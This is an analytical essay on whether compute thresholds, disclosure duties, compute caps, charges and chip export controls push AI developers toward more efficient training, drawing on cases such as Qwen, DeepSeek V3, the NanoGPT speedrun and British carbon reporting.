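After the academic Ethan Mollick wrote about Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, Anthropic told him that it would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Mollick's account on his blog. At the prices used earlier, $30 million buys between 1 and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model was probably at or above the European threshold and well below the American one.

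That is too far below the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to count as bunching. A developer trying to avoid the threshold could have used at least three times as much compute and still stayed under it. Anthropic also told Mollick that future models would be much bigger, which doesn't suggest a plan to stay below any threshold.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has reportedly claimed more broadly that most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The claim is unconfirmed without his original post, and its exact wording matters because "most" could include many small models alongside a flagship far above the threshold. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong forum post, includes a guess that Anthropic "probably" trained Mythos 5 in a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would be 13 times the American threshold and still consistent with McCandlish's claim.

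Even if the claim is accurate, it doesn't explain why the models were that size. California's definitions make avoiding the threshold an unlikely reason. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained, or begun to train, a single model above 10²⁶ FLOP. A company with one such model already has the duties that apply to the developer as a whole, so it gains less by keeping its next model below the threshold.

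Anthropic's lobbying also suggests that it isn't trying to avoid thresholds. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed obligations for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If most Claude models are below 10²⁶ FLOP, this lower threshold would cover more of them. The proposal might still benefit Anthropic commercially, since the company already does much of the required work and some of its rivals may not.

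xAI's Grok-3, the first model known to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, is a clearer case of a developer that didn't stay below. It came out the month after President Trump rescinded the American reporting order, which might suggest that xAI had waited for the rule to disappear. But Elon Musk had announced in early January 2025 that pre-training was complete, so xAI had done most of the computing while the order was still in force.

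Alibaba's Qwen models look more like avoidance. The company's technical reports give enough detail to estimate compute with the usual formula:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B, June 2024 | 72 billion | 7 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Qwen2.5 72B, September 2024 | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Qwen3 235B, April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

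Qwen2.5 was trained with 22% less compute than the European threshold. If Alibaba had then trained another dense model with 72 billion parameters on Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, it would have used about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceeded the threshold. Instead, four months before the European duties began to apply, it switched its largest model to a mixture-of-experts design and stayed below the threshold.

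This fits Ball's prediction in Hyperdimensional, since it is a real technical change that keeps a developer under a threshold, but a company would also do it to save money. DeepSeek had shown four months earlier that a mixture-of-experts model could perform very well on a small budget, and such models are cheaper to run for customers. Alibaba had used the 72-billion-parameter size since 2023, before the EU had agreed on its threshold, so Qwen2.5's position just below it could be a coincidence. The figures are no better evidence for the regulatory explanation than for the commercial one.

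### Why outside estimates are too imprecise

Qwen is unusual because Alibaba publishes the number of parameters and training tokens. Most leading American developers publish neither for their best models. An outsider may know roughly how many chips a company used and for how long, but not how much of their capacity was used. That uncertainty alone can make the highest estimate three times the lowest. With the number of chips and the length of the run also in doubt, an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two to five.

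For example, outsiders can't confidently count OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, as above or below the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, even though it is one of the world's most widely used models. The LessWrong post implies that the computing system that probably trained it could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but OpenAI may not have used all of that. Epoch AI regards Grok-3, a later model, as the first known to have passed 10²⁶.

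Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.14 × 10²⁶ FLOP and shortens it to 10²⁶ to avoid $1 million in compliance costs. If outside estimates are accurate to within a factor of two, they could put the model anywhere from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By the calculation above, about nine new models a year would fall in that range. At most one of them would have been shortened, by about an eighth of its planned compute. If estimates could be off by a factor of five, the range would contain about 21 models.

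Restricting the test to models with published details would remove most of the error. But companies that avoid thresholds may not publish these details, since secrecy is one reason to avoid a threshold.

Regulators don't have the necessary data either. The European Commission should learn from developers' notifications about models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but not necessarily about those just below. It could notice a shortage of models just above the threshold but might miss a matching excess just below it. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in the state's law, and must consider whether people other than the developer can verify which models are covered.

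### What a developer's own records could show

A developer's confidential records may show what it would have done without a rule, which researchers using a bunching test have to estimate. Before a large run, a developer's staff normally train smaller models, predict how performance will rise with compute, and ask for a certain number of chips for a certain time. An auditor could compare the compute in that first plan with the compute in the final one.

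The best evidence of whether a threshold led a developer to shrink a training run would be the date of the change and the reason for it. If a company cut a run from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a week after its lawyers described the European requirements, and left the reserved chips idle, the rule was probably the cause. If it made the same cut because performance had stopped improving or a rival had released a model early, the threshold was incidental. Chip logs would show whether the reported total was right.

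Records of research decisions could answer the harder question of whether a threshold leads to better methods. A proposal to fund a more efficient design might list staying below 10²⁵ FLOP among its benefits. An auditor could then ask whether the company would have approved the project for its savings in compute alone. Twenty such reviews, published without company names, would provide better evidence on whether developers avoid thresholds than Epoch AI's whole database.

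## What disclosure of compute and energy use does by itself

Without a threshold, a duty to publish training compute could make training more efficient only if somebody read the figures and reacted in a way that mattered to the developer. Customers and investors might favour a company that needs less compute than its rivals, and a company with wasteful methods might fear for its reputation. Researchers might try to beat a published figure. Managers who had never added up their company's training compute might find some they could do without. Rivals might learn that a better method exists and, if the developer also published the details, copy it.

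Most of these reactions require the public to see the figures:

| Channel | Who has to see the figures | Does a confidential report to a government help? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison by customers and investors | Buyers and shareholders | No |
| Reputation | The press and the public | No |
| Competition among researchers | Other researchers, who also need to know how well the model performs | No |
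| Internal measurement | The developer's own managers | Yes, if they didn't already keep count |
| Spread of methods | Rivals, who also need technical details | No |

The reports under Executive Order 14110 would have gone to the Commerce Department in confidence, so they could have encouraged efficiency only by making companies measure their own training runs. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run already measures it closely.

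Even if developers publish their compute and energy use, customers are unlikely to put much pressure on them to train more efficiently. Customers pay for answers, and they can't tell from the training compute how good or how cheap those answers will be.

### The original case for reporting

In 2019, two groups of researchers proposed that scientists publish how much computation their results required. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, examined the logs of one prize-winning project in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Training the final model once took 120 hours on a single graphics chip (GPU), which would have cost $52 to $175 to rent. Over six months, the whole project used about 240,000 GPU-hours across 4,789 training jobs, 2,000 times as many hours as the final run, at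 an estimated cost of $103,000 to $350,000.

Strubell and colleagues recommended that researchers report training time, computing resources and how much a model's results depend on tuning its settings. Readers could then weigh a model's accuracy against the time and computing it required, and see whether a new model had beaten an older one only because its developers had spent longer tuning it.

Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, wanted efficiency to count as a research achievement alongside accuracy. They looked at 60 papers from leading conferences and found that between 75% and 90%, depending on the conference, aimed mainly at better accuracy. They asked researchers to publish a "price tag" for each result, which others could then try to beat. They express the cost of a result as:

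Cost ∝ E × D × H

E is the compute needed to process one example, D is the number of examples in the training data, and H is the number of experiments with different settings. Halving any of the three halves the total compute. The European Commission's count of training compute leaves out exploratory research, and therefore most of H. H was by far the largest factor in the project that Strubell and colleagues studied.

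Schwartz and colleagues chose the number of operations as their unit. Carbon emissions depend on the local electricity supply, and energy use and running time depend on the hardware, so none of these measures allows a fair comparison of methods. Strubell and colleagues estimated that an automated search for a better translation model would have cost $940,000 to $3.2 million on Nvidia's P100 chips, but $44,000 to $147,000 on Google's. Anyone comparing these costs could have mistaken the change of chip for a 21-fold improvement in method.

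### What conference checklists changed

Conference organisers took up part of the idea. In 2020, the main NLP conferences began to require authors to complete a checklist when they submitted a paper. Authors had to state whether the paper described their computing infrastructure, the average running time and the number of parameters in each model, but they didn't have to include these details. None of the 19 items concerned the number of operations.

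Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 of these checklists from 2020 and 2021. Authors reported eight of ten items more often than in 50 papers from 2018 that other researchers had checked by hand. The increase is uncertain because the later figures are the authors' own claims. At NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, 38.8% of authors said in 2019 that they had shared their code, but reviewers confirmed this for only 27.7% of all authors. Reporting in the NLP checklists seems to have stopped improving after the initial rise. Among submissions without code, 30% reported every efficiency item and 21% reported none.

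Authors who ticked more items on the checklist were more likely to have their papers accepted, which may encourage authors to report more. But an author could tick the box for running time whether training took an hour or a month.

NeurIPS now goes further, telling authors to give the compute for each experiment, estimate the total and disclose whether failed or preliminary experiments added to it, according to the guidelines reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024). The organisers reject papers without a checklist, but they generally don't reject a paper for answering "No". *Bridging the gap to real-world language-grounded visual concept learning* (2025), a computer-vision paper, meets part of the request. It reports using a server with eight Nvidia chips and about 48 GPU-hours for each dataset, but doesn't give the number of operations.

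*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence over a longer period. It examined 13,921 papers from three NLP conferences. The share of papers that reported both the GPU model and the number of GPUs rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025. The median reported computing power rose almost 14-fold over the same period, mainly because researchers used newer chips and more of them. More reporting didn't lead researchers to use less hardware. It might still have made their methods more efficient, but the study could not detect this because it measured the chips' peak speed and not how long researchers used them.

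No study has established that a checklist led researchers to train more efficiently. Showing this would require comparing similar researchers with and without a checklist, which is hard to do because authors at a conference usually face the same requirements.

### Efficiency contests

Public contests provide the best evidence that disclosure can improve training methods. Stanford University researchers launched an early one, DAWNBench, in 2017. Entrants tried to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy in the shortest time or at the lowest cost. The best training time on ImageNet fell from more than a week to under three minutes by 2020, but entrants could use as many chips as they liked, so much of the gain came from using more hardware.

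MLPerf, an industry benchmark, has the same weakness as a measure of methods. In June 2023, Nvidia and a partner completed its test based on GPT-3 in 10.9 minutes, using 3,584 H100 chips. Five months later, Nvidia did it in 3.9 minutes with 10,752 of them. The faster run used three times as many chips, and total chip time rose slightly. In MLPerf's main division, entrants must also train the same model, which leaves little room for new methods.

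The NanoGPT speedrun comes closer to isolating better methods because everyone uses the same hardware. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan (2024) challenges anyone to train a small language model on eight H100s until its error in predicting text falls to a set level. Entrants must keep the same training text but can change almost anything else. They must submit enough runs to show they didn't reach the target by luck, and the contest publishes their code.

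| Date | Best time | Speed relative to the start | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 | Jordan |
| October 2024, with a new optimiser called Muon | 24.9 minutes | 1.8 | Jordan |
| November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | 8.9 | Jordan |
| February 2025 | 3.0 minutes | 15 | Jordan |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 31 | METR (2026) |
| June 2026 | 77.34 seconds | 35 | Wang (2026) |

The last time comes from a social media post by Yiping Wang about another team's result.

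Most of the early gain would have lowered the FLOP count that a compute threshold uses. The original method needed 10 billion tokens, while the method of early 2025 needed 0.73 billion. For a model with 124 million parameters, the usual formula gives a fall from 7.4 × 10¹⁸ to 5.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, nearly 14-fold, compared with a 15-fold fall in training time. The comparison is rough because entrants also changed the model's design. The forum post *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* reaches a similar conclusion from AI-generated estimates for the whole series of records.

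Other changes saved time without removing operations. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) sorts the early records by type. Upgrading a software library cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes, and storing some intermediate results in a 16-bit format cut it from 8.2 to 7.8 minutes. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that took 1.6 seconds off the record, largely by improving how the chips loaded data from memory.

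A well-known estimate of how much the cost of training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has fallen combines all these sources of progress. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that the cost fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73, or 600-fold. Chip-hours fell about 220-fold, and the price of each hour fell from $8 to $3. The newer chips are also much faster, so the improvement in methods must be well below 220-fold. The starting cost is uncertain. Strubell and colleagues estimated it at $12,902 to $43,008, and the low figure would reduce the total gain to about 177-fold. They had to rely on what GPT-2's developers had said on Reddit for the length of the training run.

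### What made the speedrun work

The contest has so far done more to spread good training methods than to produce new ones. METR classified all 77 records that 36 contributors had set by March 2026. Ideas taken directly from existing papers and software made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing ideas made it another 3.0 times faster, and new inventions another 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, the ideas taken directly account for over half of the improvement and the inventions for about 14%.

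Inventions became more common once entrants had used up the obvious improvements. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a 2025 forum post, reports that many of that year's improvements had appeared only in the contest's code.

Muon, the only invention among the early records, has had the most influence. In the speedrun, it reached the same result as the standard optimiser with about a third less training data and added less than 2% to running time. Chinese developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are thousands of times larger than the contest's model. Without any legal requirement, a small public competition produced a method that reduces the number of operations in large commercial training runs.

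Other gains may not carry over to large models. Jordan concedes that some of the contest's methods are unlikely to work at scale. When he applied the October 2024 version to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the cost of training fell from $576 to $233, a factor of about 2.5. On the small model, the same version was about 3.5 times as fast as the original.

The search for a faster training method can also use far more compute than the final run. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents working on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. Their best result needed 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry. To save that 2%, the agents made about 10,000 runs and used 14,000 GPU-hours, or 1.4 per run. If the improvement were useful only for this small model, other people would have to train it about half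 a million times to save as much compute as the search used. The contest therefore rewards less compute per example (E) or less training data (D), in the terms Schwartz and colleagues use, but not fewer experiments (H).

Legal disclosure lacks most of what made the speedrun work. At $2 per chip-hour, a three-minute run on eight chips costs about 80 cents, so hobbyists can enter and others can check their results. Every entrant also aims for the same performance. A reader who learns only that DeepSeek-V3 took less training compute than the largest Qwen3 model can't tell which developer had the better method, because the models may differ in capability. Entrants take part because they want recognition, and Jordan promises record holders "all the clout". A company that files a report because the law requires it may prefer to avoid attention.

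### Europe's energy records

Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute they used for training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption, even if the model falls below the threshold for systemic risk. If they don't know the energy consumption, they may estimate it from the compute. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

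The public doesn't see these figures. Developers give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. They must also provide information to companies that build on their models, but the Act's list of that information, in Annex XII, doesn't include energy. The duty might lead a small developer to measure its energy use for the first time, but customers can't use the figures to compare models, and researchers can't use them as a benchmark to improve on.

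If the figures did become public, publishing energy use would encourage different improvements from publishing compute. Higher chip utilisation, low-precision arithmetic and newer chips all save energy without reducing the number of operations. A developer could therefore improve its published energy figure every year just by replacing its chips.

### British carbon reporting

The closest evidence on whether mandatory disclosure changes behaviour comes from carbon emissions. Since 2013, listed British companies have had to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance*, compared how emissions changed at these firms and at similar firms elsewhere in Europe that faced no requirement. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes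 that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The British firms cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in gross profit margins.

The firms in both groups already had to pay for emissions under the EU's carbon market, much as AI developers already pay for compute. A public register also listed emissions from individual plants, so the British rule mainly made existing information easier for investors and others to find. Disclosure still seems to have had an effect beyond that of the carbon price, which suggests that a company facing a high cost may not have already made every worthwhile saving.

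An 8% reduction in the compute needed for a given model would be modest next to the usual pace of progress. If that compute falls to a third of its previous level each year, developers achieve the same saving in about four weeks. The effect could also be smaller for AI. Lower carbon emissions make a company look better because the public generally regards emissions as harmful, but lower training compute might make a developer look either efficient or unable to keep up.

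### Secrets, flattering figures and boasting

A rival can use a published compute total to estimate how much data a model was trained on. It would apply the usual formula, after estimating how many parameters the model uses per token, for instance from the speed and price of its answers. The result may help the rival plan its own training run, but it would do less to spread better techniques because it reveals little about which data or methods the developer used.

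Companies can also choose measures that make them look efficient. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) report in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that Google has cut emissions per prompt more than 30-fold, while AI's total emissions have kept rising because people use it more. Emissions per prompt don't show whether training has become more efficient. Similarly, a developer can publish the compute for its final run and leave out its experiments. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI could present GPT-5 as either a reduction in training compute from GPT-4.5 or an increase in total compute.

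A contest's measure can stop detecting improvements even when everyone competes honestly. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar race to train a model that works with databases, in which the best time fell from more than 41 minutes to about five. Checking the model's accuracy now takes 60% of that time. The model has already passed the target by the first scheduled check, so a faster training method wouldn't register until the organisers changed the schedule.

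Disclosure could also encourage larger training runs. If investors or customers can't easily judge a model's quality, they may take a huge compute figure as a sign of strength, so a developer may want to publish the biggest number it can. Chen and colleagues found a weak version of this pattern in research. Among papers of the same year and topic, those reporting ten times as much GPU power ranked about 3.5 percentage points higher in citations. Papers using more GPUs were also more likely to win awards. More hardware may have produced better research, but academics evidently didn't penalise authors for reporting heavy GPU use.

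### How much developers disclose now

Academic authors have become more open about their hardware, but leading commercial developers still publish little about their training. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues noted that most well-known commercial models had no published figure for training compute, so they had to use outside estimates for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Bornstein and Bedi report that Google and the French company Mistral have since published environmental figures voluntarily.

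Experience with a separate duty in the AI Act suggests that a legal requirement may not be enough to change this. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported in March 2026 that it had found no such summary from any leading developer, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. It also found five from other developers, four of them adequate, including those from Hugging Face and Swiss AI. Well-funded companies could presumably have done the same.

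Blankvoort and colleagues suspected that the large companies were taking advantage of the year before August 2026, when the Commission could begin imposing fines. They could see that the summaries were missing, but an outsider can't make the same check for compute and energy, because a developer can comply fully without publishing either figure.

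## What binding limits on compute do to efficiency research

The compliance cost K limits how much a reporting threshold can change the value of a better training method, because a developer can pay K and train above the threshold. A compute cap doesn't allow this, so it could raise or lower that value by much more.

### The value of a better method under a cap

Suppose a developer trains with as much compute as the cap allows. Its model has effective compute E = A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is stuck at the cap, and it brings in revenue V(E). If researchers improve efficiency by 1%, E also rises by 1%, and revenue rises by about 1% of:

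E × V′(E)

Here V′(E) is the extra revenue from one more unit of effective compute. A tighter cap lowers E, which changes the product in two ways. The developer has a worse model, so one more unit of effective compute is usually worth more. But a 1% improvement applies to fewer operations, so it adds fewer units.

The net effect depends on how quickly returns diminish. The table shows what happens to the value of a small efficiency gain when a government cuts the cap to a quarter of its previous level.

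| Revenue, V(E) | E × V′(E) | Value of the gain after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| a × ln E | a | Unchanged |
| E^½ | ½ × E^½ | Half as much |
| M − E^(−½) | ½ × E^(−½) | Twice as much |

With logarithmic revenue, the two effects cancel. With a square root, or any other power θ between 0 and 1, E × V′(E) equals θ × E^θ, which shrinks as the cap tightens. In the last row, revenue approaches a ceiling, M, so returns diminish faster than with a logarithm, and a tighter cap makes better methods more valuable.

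A cap therefore doesn't always make better methods worth more. Suppose a developer with logarithmic revenue would spend $400 million on compute without a cap. A 10% gain in efficiency is worth about $38 million to it, and is worth the same if a cap holds its compute spending to $100 million. But the cap also frees the $300 million that the developer would have spent on compute. If it had been short of money for research, it might now hire more researchers.

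A developer that needs a fixed level of capability would respond differently. If its product requires four times the effective compute that its current method provides at the cap, it gets no value from an efficiency gain until the gain reaches fourfold. A cap could therefore push the company towards ambitious research projects, but it could also lead the company to wait for others to make the gain. At the threefold yearly progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, the rest of the field would close a fourfold gap in about 15 months.

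*When does labor scarcity encourage innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) shows that scarcity of labour encourages technological advances that reduce the marginal product of labour, meaning the extra output from one more worker, and discourages advances that increase it. Acemoglu calls the first kind of technology strongly labour saving and the second strongly labour complementary.

For the capped developer, the marginal product of compute is the revenue from one more operation, A × V′(A × C). A small rise in A changes it at the rate:

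V′(E) + E × V″(E)

Acemoglu's condition depends on the slope of E × V′(E), which is V′(E) + E × V″(E), where V″(E) measures how quickly V′(E) changes. The condition therefore gives the same three cases as the table. If revenue follows a square root, a better method makes each operation more valuable, and scarce compute discourages the search for one. Acemoglu shows that technology can be strongly labour saving in plausible conditions, but not in many standard models of the economy. So there is no general rule that scarcity leads to invention.

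Nobody knows which row of the table describes AI companies. A language model's error in predicting text falls towards a minimum as compute rises, which resembles the last row, but customers might pay a lot for a small reduction in error.

### What the chip controls limited

US export controls are the closest real example of a binding limit on compute. They restrict which chips a Chinese company can buy but don't cap the number of operations it can perform, so a company could still use more of the weaker chips or run them longer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that Chinese firms also stockpiled chips and found workarounds through cloud services.

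The October 2022 rule led to the H800, which has slower connections. The US government then tightened the controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024 (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025). Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) report in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that by early 2026 the rules had left a 23.6-fold performance gap between the best controlled and uncontrolled chips, which newer policy changes could reduce to 3.54-fold.

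DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s and released it in December 2024. Bornstein and Bedi argue, with DeepSeek as their main example, that US export controls on chips gave Chinese developers a strong incentive to find efficient methods. They think much milder incentives could have a similar effect elsewhere.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares V3's 2.79 million chip-hours with the 30.84 million that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse. That is an 11-fold difference, and the operation counts given earlier differ by almost the same factor. DeepSeek therefore saved chip time by performing fewer operations, not by getting more operations out of each chip-hour.

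### Which of DeepSeek's techniques answered the controls

If the 2022 rule shaped DeepSeek's research, the clearest signs should be in how the company handled communication between chips, where the H800 was weak. DeepSeek's technical report describes several techniques for this, along with others that save money on any hardware.

| Technique | What it reduces | Connection with the H800's limits |
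|---|---|---|
| Not splitting individual layers across chips | Traffic between chips in the same server | Direct |
| Calculating while data are in transit | Time spent waiting for data | Partial: useful on any chip, more so on one with slow links |
| Sending each token to experts on at most four servers | Traffic between servers | Weak: these links were slower than the chip's own, even on the H800 |
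| Mixture-of-experts | Operations per token | None, and it adds traffic between chips |
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory needed to keep track of earlier text | None |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Time per operation, and memory | None |

The mixture-of-experts design lowered the operation count the most, but it is poorly suited to a limit on communication between chips. Sanderson and colleagues point out that such models need a lot of memory and fast connections because their experts sit on many chips. A developer reacting only to slow connections would have had a reason to avoid the design. A general shortage of chips would be a reason to use it, but so would a wish to save money.

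The communication techniques seem to have made up for most of the H800's handicap. Meta and DeepSeek both performed about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour. But DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than the 16-bit numbers Meta used, so some of the handicap probably remained.

DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had "never been the problem" and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (quoted by Sanderson and colleagues). This is good evidence that the company wanted more chips than it could get, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek would have chosen less efficient methods if it could have bought more chips.

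### Whether the controls caused the gains

Researchers who were not subject to the controls developed most of the methods in V3. A 2017 paper had used mixture-of-experts in language models, and Google's Switch Transformer, published before the October 2022 rule, trained about seven times as fast as a comparable dense model. Mistral, which could buy any Nvidia chip, released a mixture-of-experts model in December 2023. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 17 innovations in V3's pre-training and attributes five to DeepSeek. Barnett thinks even that may overstate DeepSeek's share, because developers tend to cite their own work.

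The gap in training compute between V3 and Llama 3.1 is too large to be explained by the five months between their releases. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, compute needs would have fallen by a factor of only about 1.6 in that time. But Meta's choice of a dense design, made to keep training stable, widened the gap by ruling out the most important way to save compute. Mertens and colleagues found that large gaps are also common without export controls, even between models from the same developer.

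DeepSeek may also have been unusually good at this kind of work. Gregory Allen, in testimony to the US House of Representatives, traced its methods to its parent company, High-Flyer, which uses machine learning to trade in financial markets. Such firms often run their own data centres and work intensively to make them faster. High-Flyer would have had these skills whatever the United States did.

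Kyle Chan, in separate congressional testimony, gives the controls more weight but also cites the poor performance and limited availability of Chinese chips and a shortage of capital as causes. A Chinese start-up with much less money than OpenAI would have to economise on compute even if it could buy the best chips. Weak domestic chips make the controls matter more, because companies can't easily replace the chips they can't import. David Feith testified that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, the main Chinese supplier.

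Stockpiles and secrecy make it hard to say how scarce compute was. Training V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about two months on DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s. Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million, which would have been about 20 months on the same chips, so DeepSeek could not have copied Meta's approach on that cluster in a reasonable time. But it may have had other chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* warns that the controls may have led Chinese owners to hide their systems, especially any that used smuggled chips.

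The controls probably account for some of DeepSeek's work on communication between chips, where the techniques closely match the restriction. The case is much weaker for the methods that reduced the number of operations, which are the only ones a compute threshold would reward. The policy changes that Del Sozzo and colleagues describe may provide a further test. If scarcity caused the gains, Chinese developers should use compute less efficiently as better chips become available.

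### Studies with comparison groups

No well-known study isolates the effect of the chip controls on training methods. The best causal evidence concerns an older rule. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies US restrictions from 2007 on products that China could use for both civilian and military purposes. The US government had drafted a list of 77 product categories and then dropped 18. The paper compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

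Firms that lost access to American products increased their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3% compared with the other group. The increases began quickly and grew over time. They were concentrated in companies that the state didn't own, so government orders are unlikely to explain all of the effect. The comparison isn't perfect, because the government dropped products partly for having less military importance, but other statistical methods gave similar results.

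However, more research doesn't necessarily mean using less of the scarce input. A firm that can't buy an American component may redesign its product to need fewer of them, or it may learn to make the component itself. Patents related to the restricted products rose by 65.1% at the affected firms and more than quadrupled at their Chinese suppliers. The AI equivalent of learning to make the component is Huawei designing better chips, which would leave training methods unchanged. Patents on other subjects also rose at the affected firms, by 41.6%, and some of those may describe ways to use fewer of the restricted products.

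Restrictions can also reduce innovation. Chinese companies produced fewer and lower-quality patents after the US government put them on its Entity List, which limits what American suppliers can sell to them. The effect may depend on how much a restriction damages the company. A firm that loses one input can redirect its engineers, but losing many suppliers or customers may force it to cut its research budget.

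For AI, the most direct evidence is descriptive. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted papers on AI efficiency by authors in China and the United States. After the October 2022 export controls, China's count rose relative to the US count in areas such as compression, more efficient fine-tuning and faster inference.

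Those figures count efficiency papers without showing what share of all AI research they make up. Suppose Chinese researchers doubled their total output from 1,000 papers to 2,000 and always devoted a tenth of it to efficiency, so that their efficiency papers rose from 100 to 200. If American efficiency papers rose from 100 to 120 over the same period, China would gain 80 papers on the United States without any change in its priorities. China's output of AI research did grow quickly in these years. The areas that Jin and colleagues highlight also mostly concern adapting or running already-trained models, so growth there is weak evidence about the compute needed to train a new one.

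Jin and colleagues also measured how often developers copied software projects related to language models in the weeks around four American policy announcements. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. But the researchers had to infer each developer's country from the time of day, and developers can copy a model without finding a better way to train one.

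### A price on every operation

A government could make compute scarcer without forbidding any training run by charging for each operation. Bornstein and Bedi propose a version of this called AI cap-and-trade, modelled on carbon markets. A public body would give large AI companies a yearly allowance of computing power. Companies could save what they didn't use or sell it to companies that needed more, and would face a heavy penalty for exceeding their allowance.

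In their model, a company that performs x operations at a cost of a each gets a net benefit of:

−x^(−k) − a × x

The first term represents the model's error, which falls as the company uses more compute, and k sets how fast it falls. The company does best with x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If each operation also uses up an allowance worth b, the best choice becomes (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), which is smaller. If k = ½ and the allowance costs as much as the operation itself (b = a), the company would perform 37% fewer operations.

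Unlike a reporting threshold, a charge like this makes efficiency gains more valuable even on runs far above the threshold. Suppose a company with a fixed target finds a method that cuts the cost of a $500 million training run by 10%. If a charge adds 10% to the cost of every operation, the company saves $55 million instead of $50 million. A reporting threshold adds nothing to the saving on a run that large. The threshold has the larger effect on the company described earlier that is 1% above the American threshold. It adds $1 million to the value of a 1% cut, while the charge adds only about $100,000.

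But Bornstein and Bedi prove only that companies would use fewer operations, not that they would have more reason to improve their methods. A company whose revenue grows logarithmically with compute would respond to a 10% charge by buying about 9% fewer operations. Its total spending on compute would stay the same, and a better method would be worth exactly as much to it as before. More generally, a price and a cap that lead a developer to use the same amount of compute also give it the same incentive to improve its methods, because E × V′(E) is the same under both. Under the benefit function that Bornstein and Bedi chose, the incentive does rise, by 26% in the example above, because they assume that returns diminish faster than they do with a logarithm.

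Under Bornstein and Bedi's proposal, allowances would cover only the computation used to serve customers, not training, because they think a general cap on AI development would be harsh, unrealistic and bad for research. Exempting training would encourage companies to build smaller models and train them on more text, which can increase training compute.

The formula for free allowances creates another problem:

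Allowance = operations used × benchmark power per operation × adjustment factor

This scheme would base free allowances on the number of operations a company performs, whereas a carbon market bases them on useful output, such as tonnes of steel. If regulators used an average of recent years, as the EU does for steel, a company that found a way to answer the same questions with half the operations would later receive half the free allowances. A company with chips that used 20% less power per operation than the benchmark could perform 25% more operations on the same allowance, so the scheme would reward better chips more reliably than better algorithms.

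Bornstein and Bedi also discuss taxes and refundable deposits. Under one version, a company would pay a deposit proportional to the energy it expected to use for training and get some back if training proved more efficient. They also cite a proposal to tax data-centre electricity at 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts power use at about one kilowatt per H100, so the tax would add about 5 cents to a chip-hour that costs $2, or 2.6%. The commercial incentive to save compute would still be nearly 40 times as large as the tax.

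### Energy prices and household appliances

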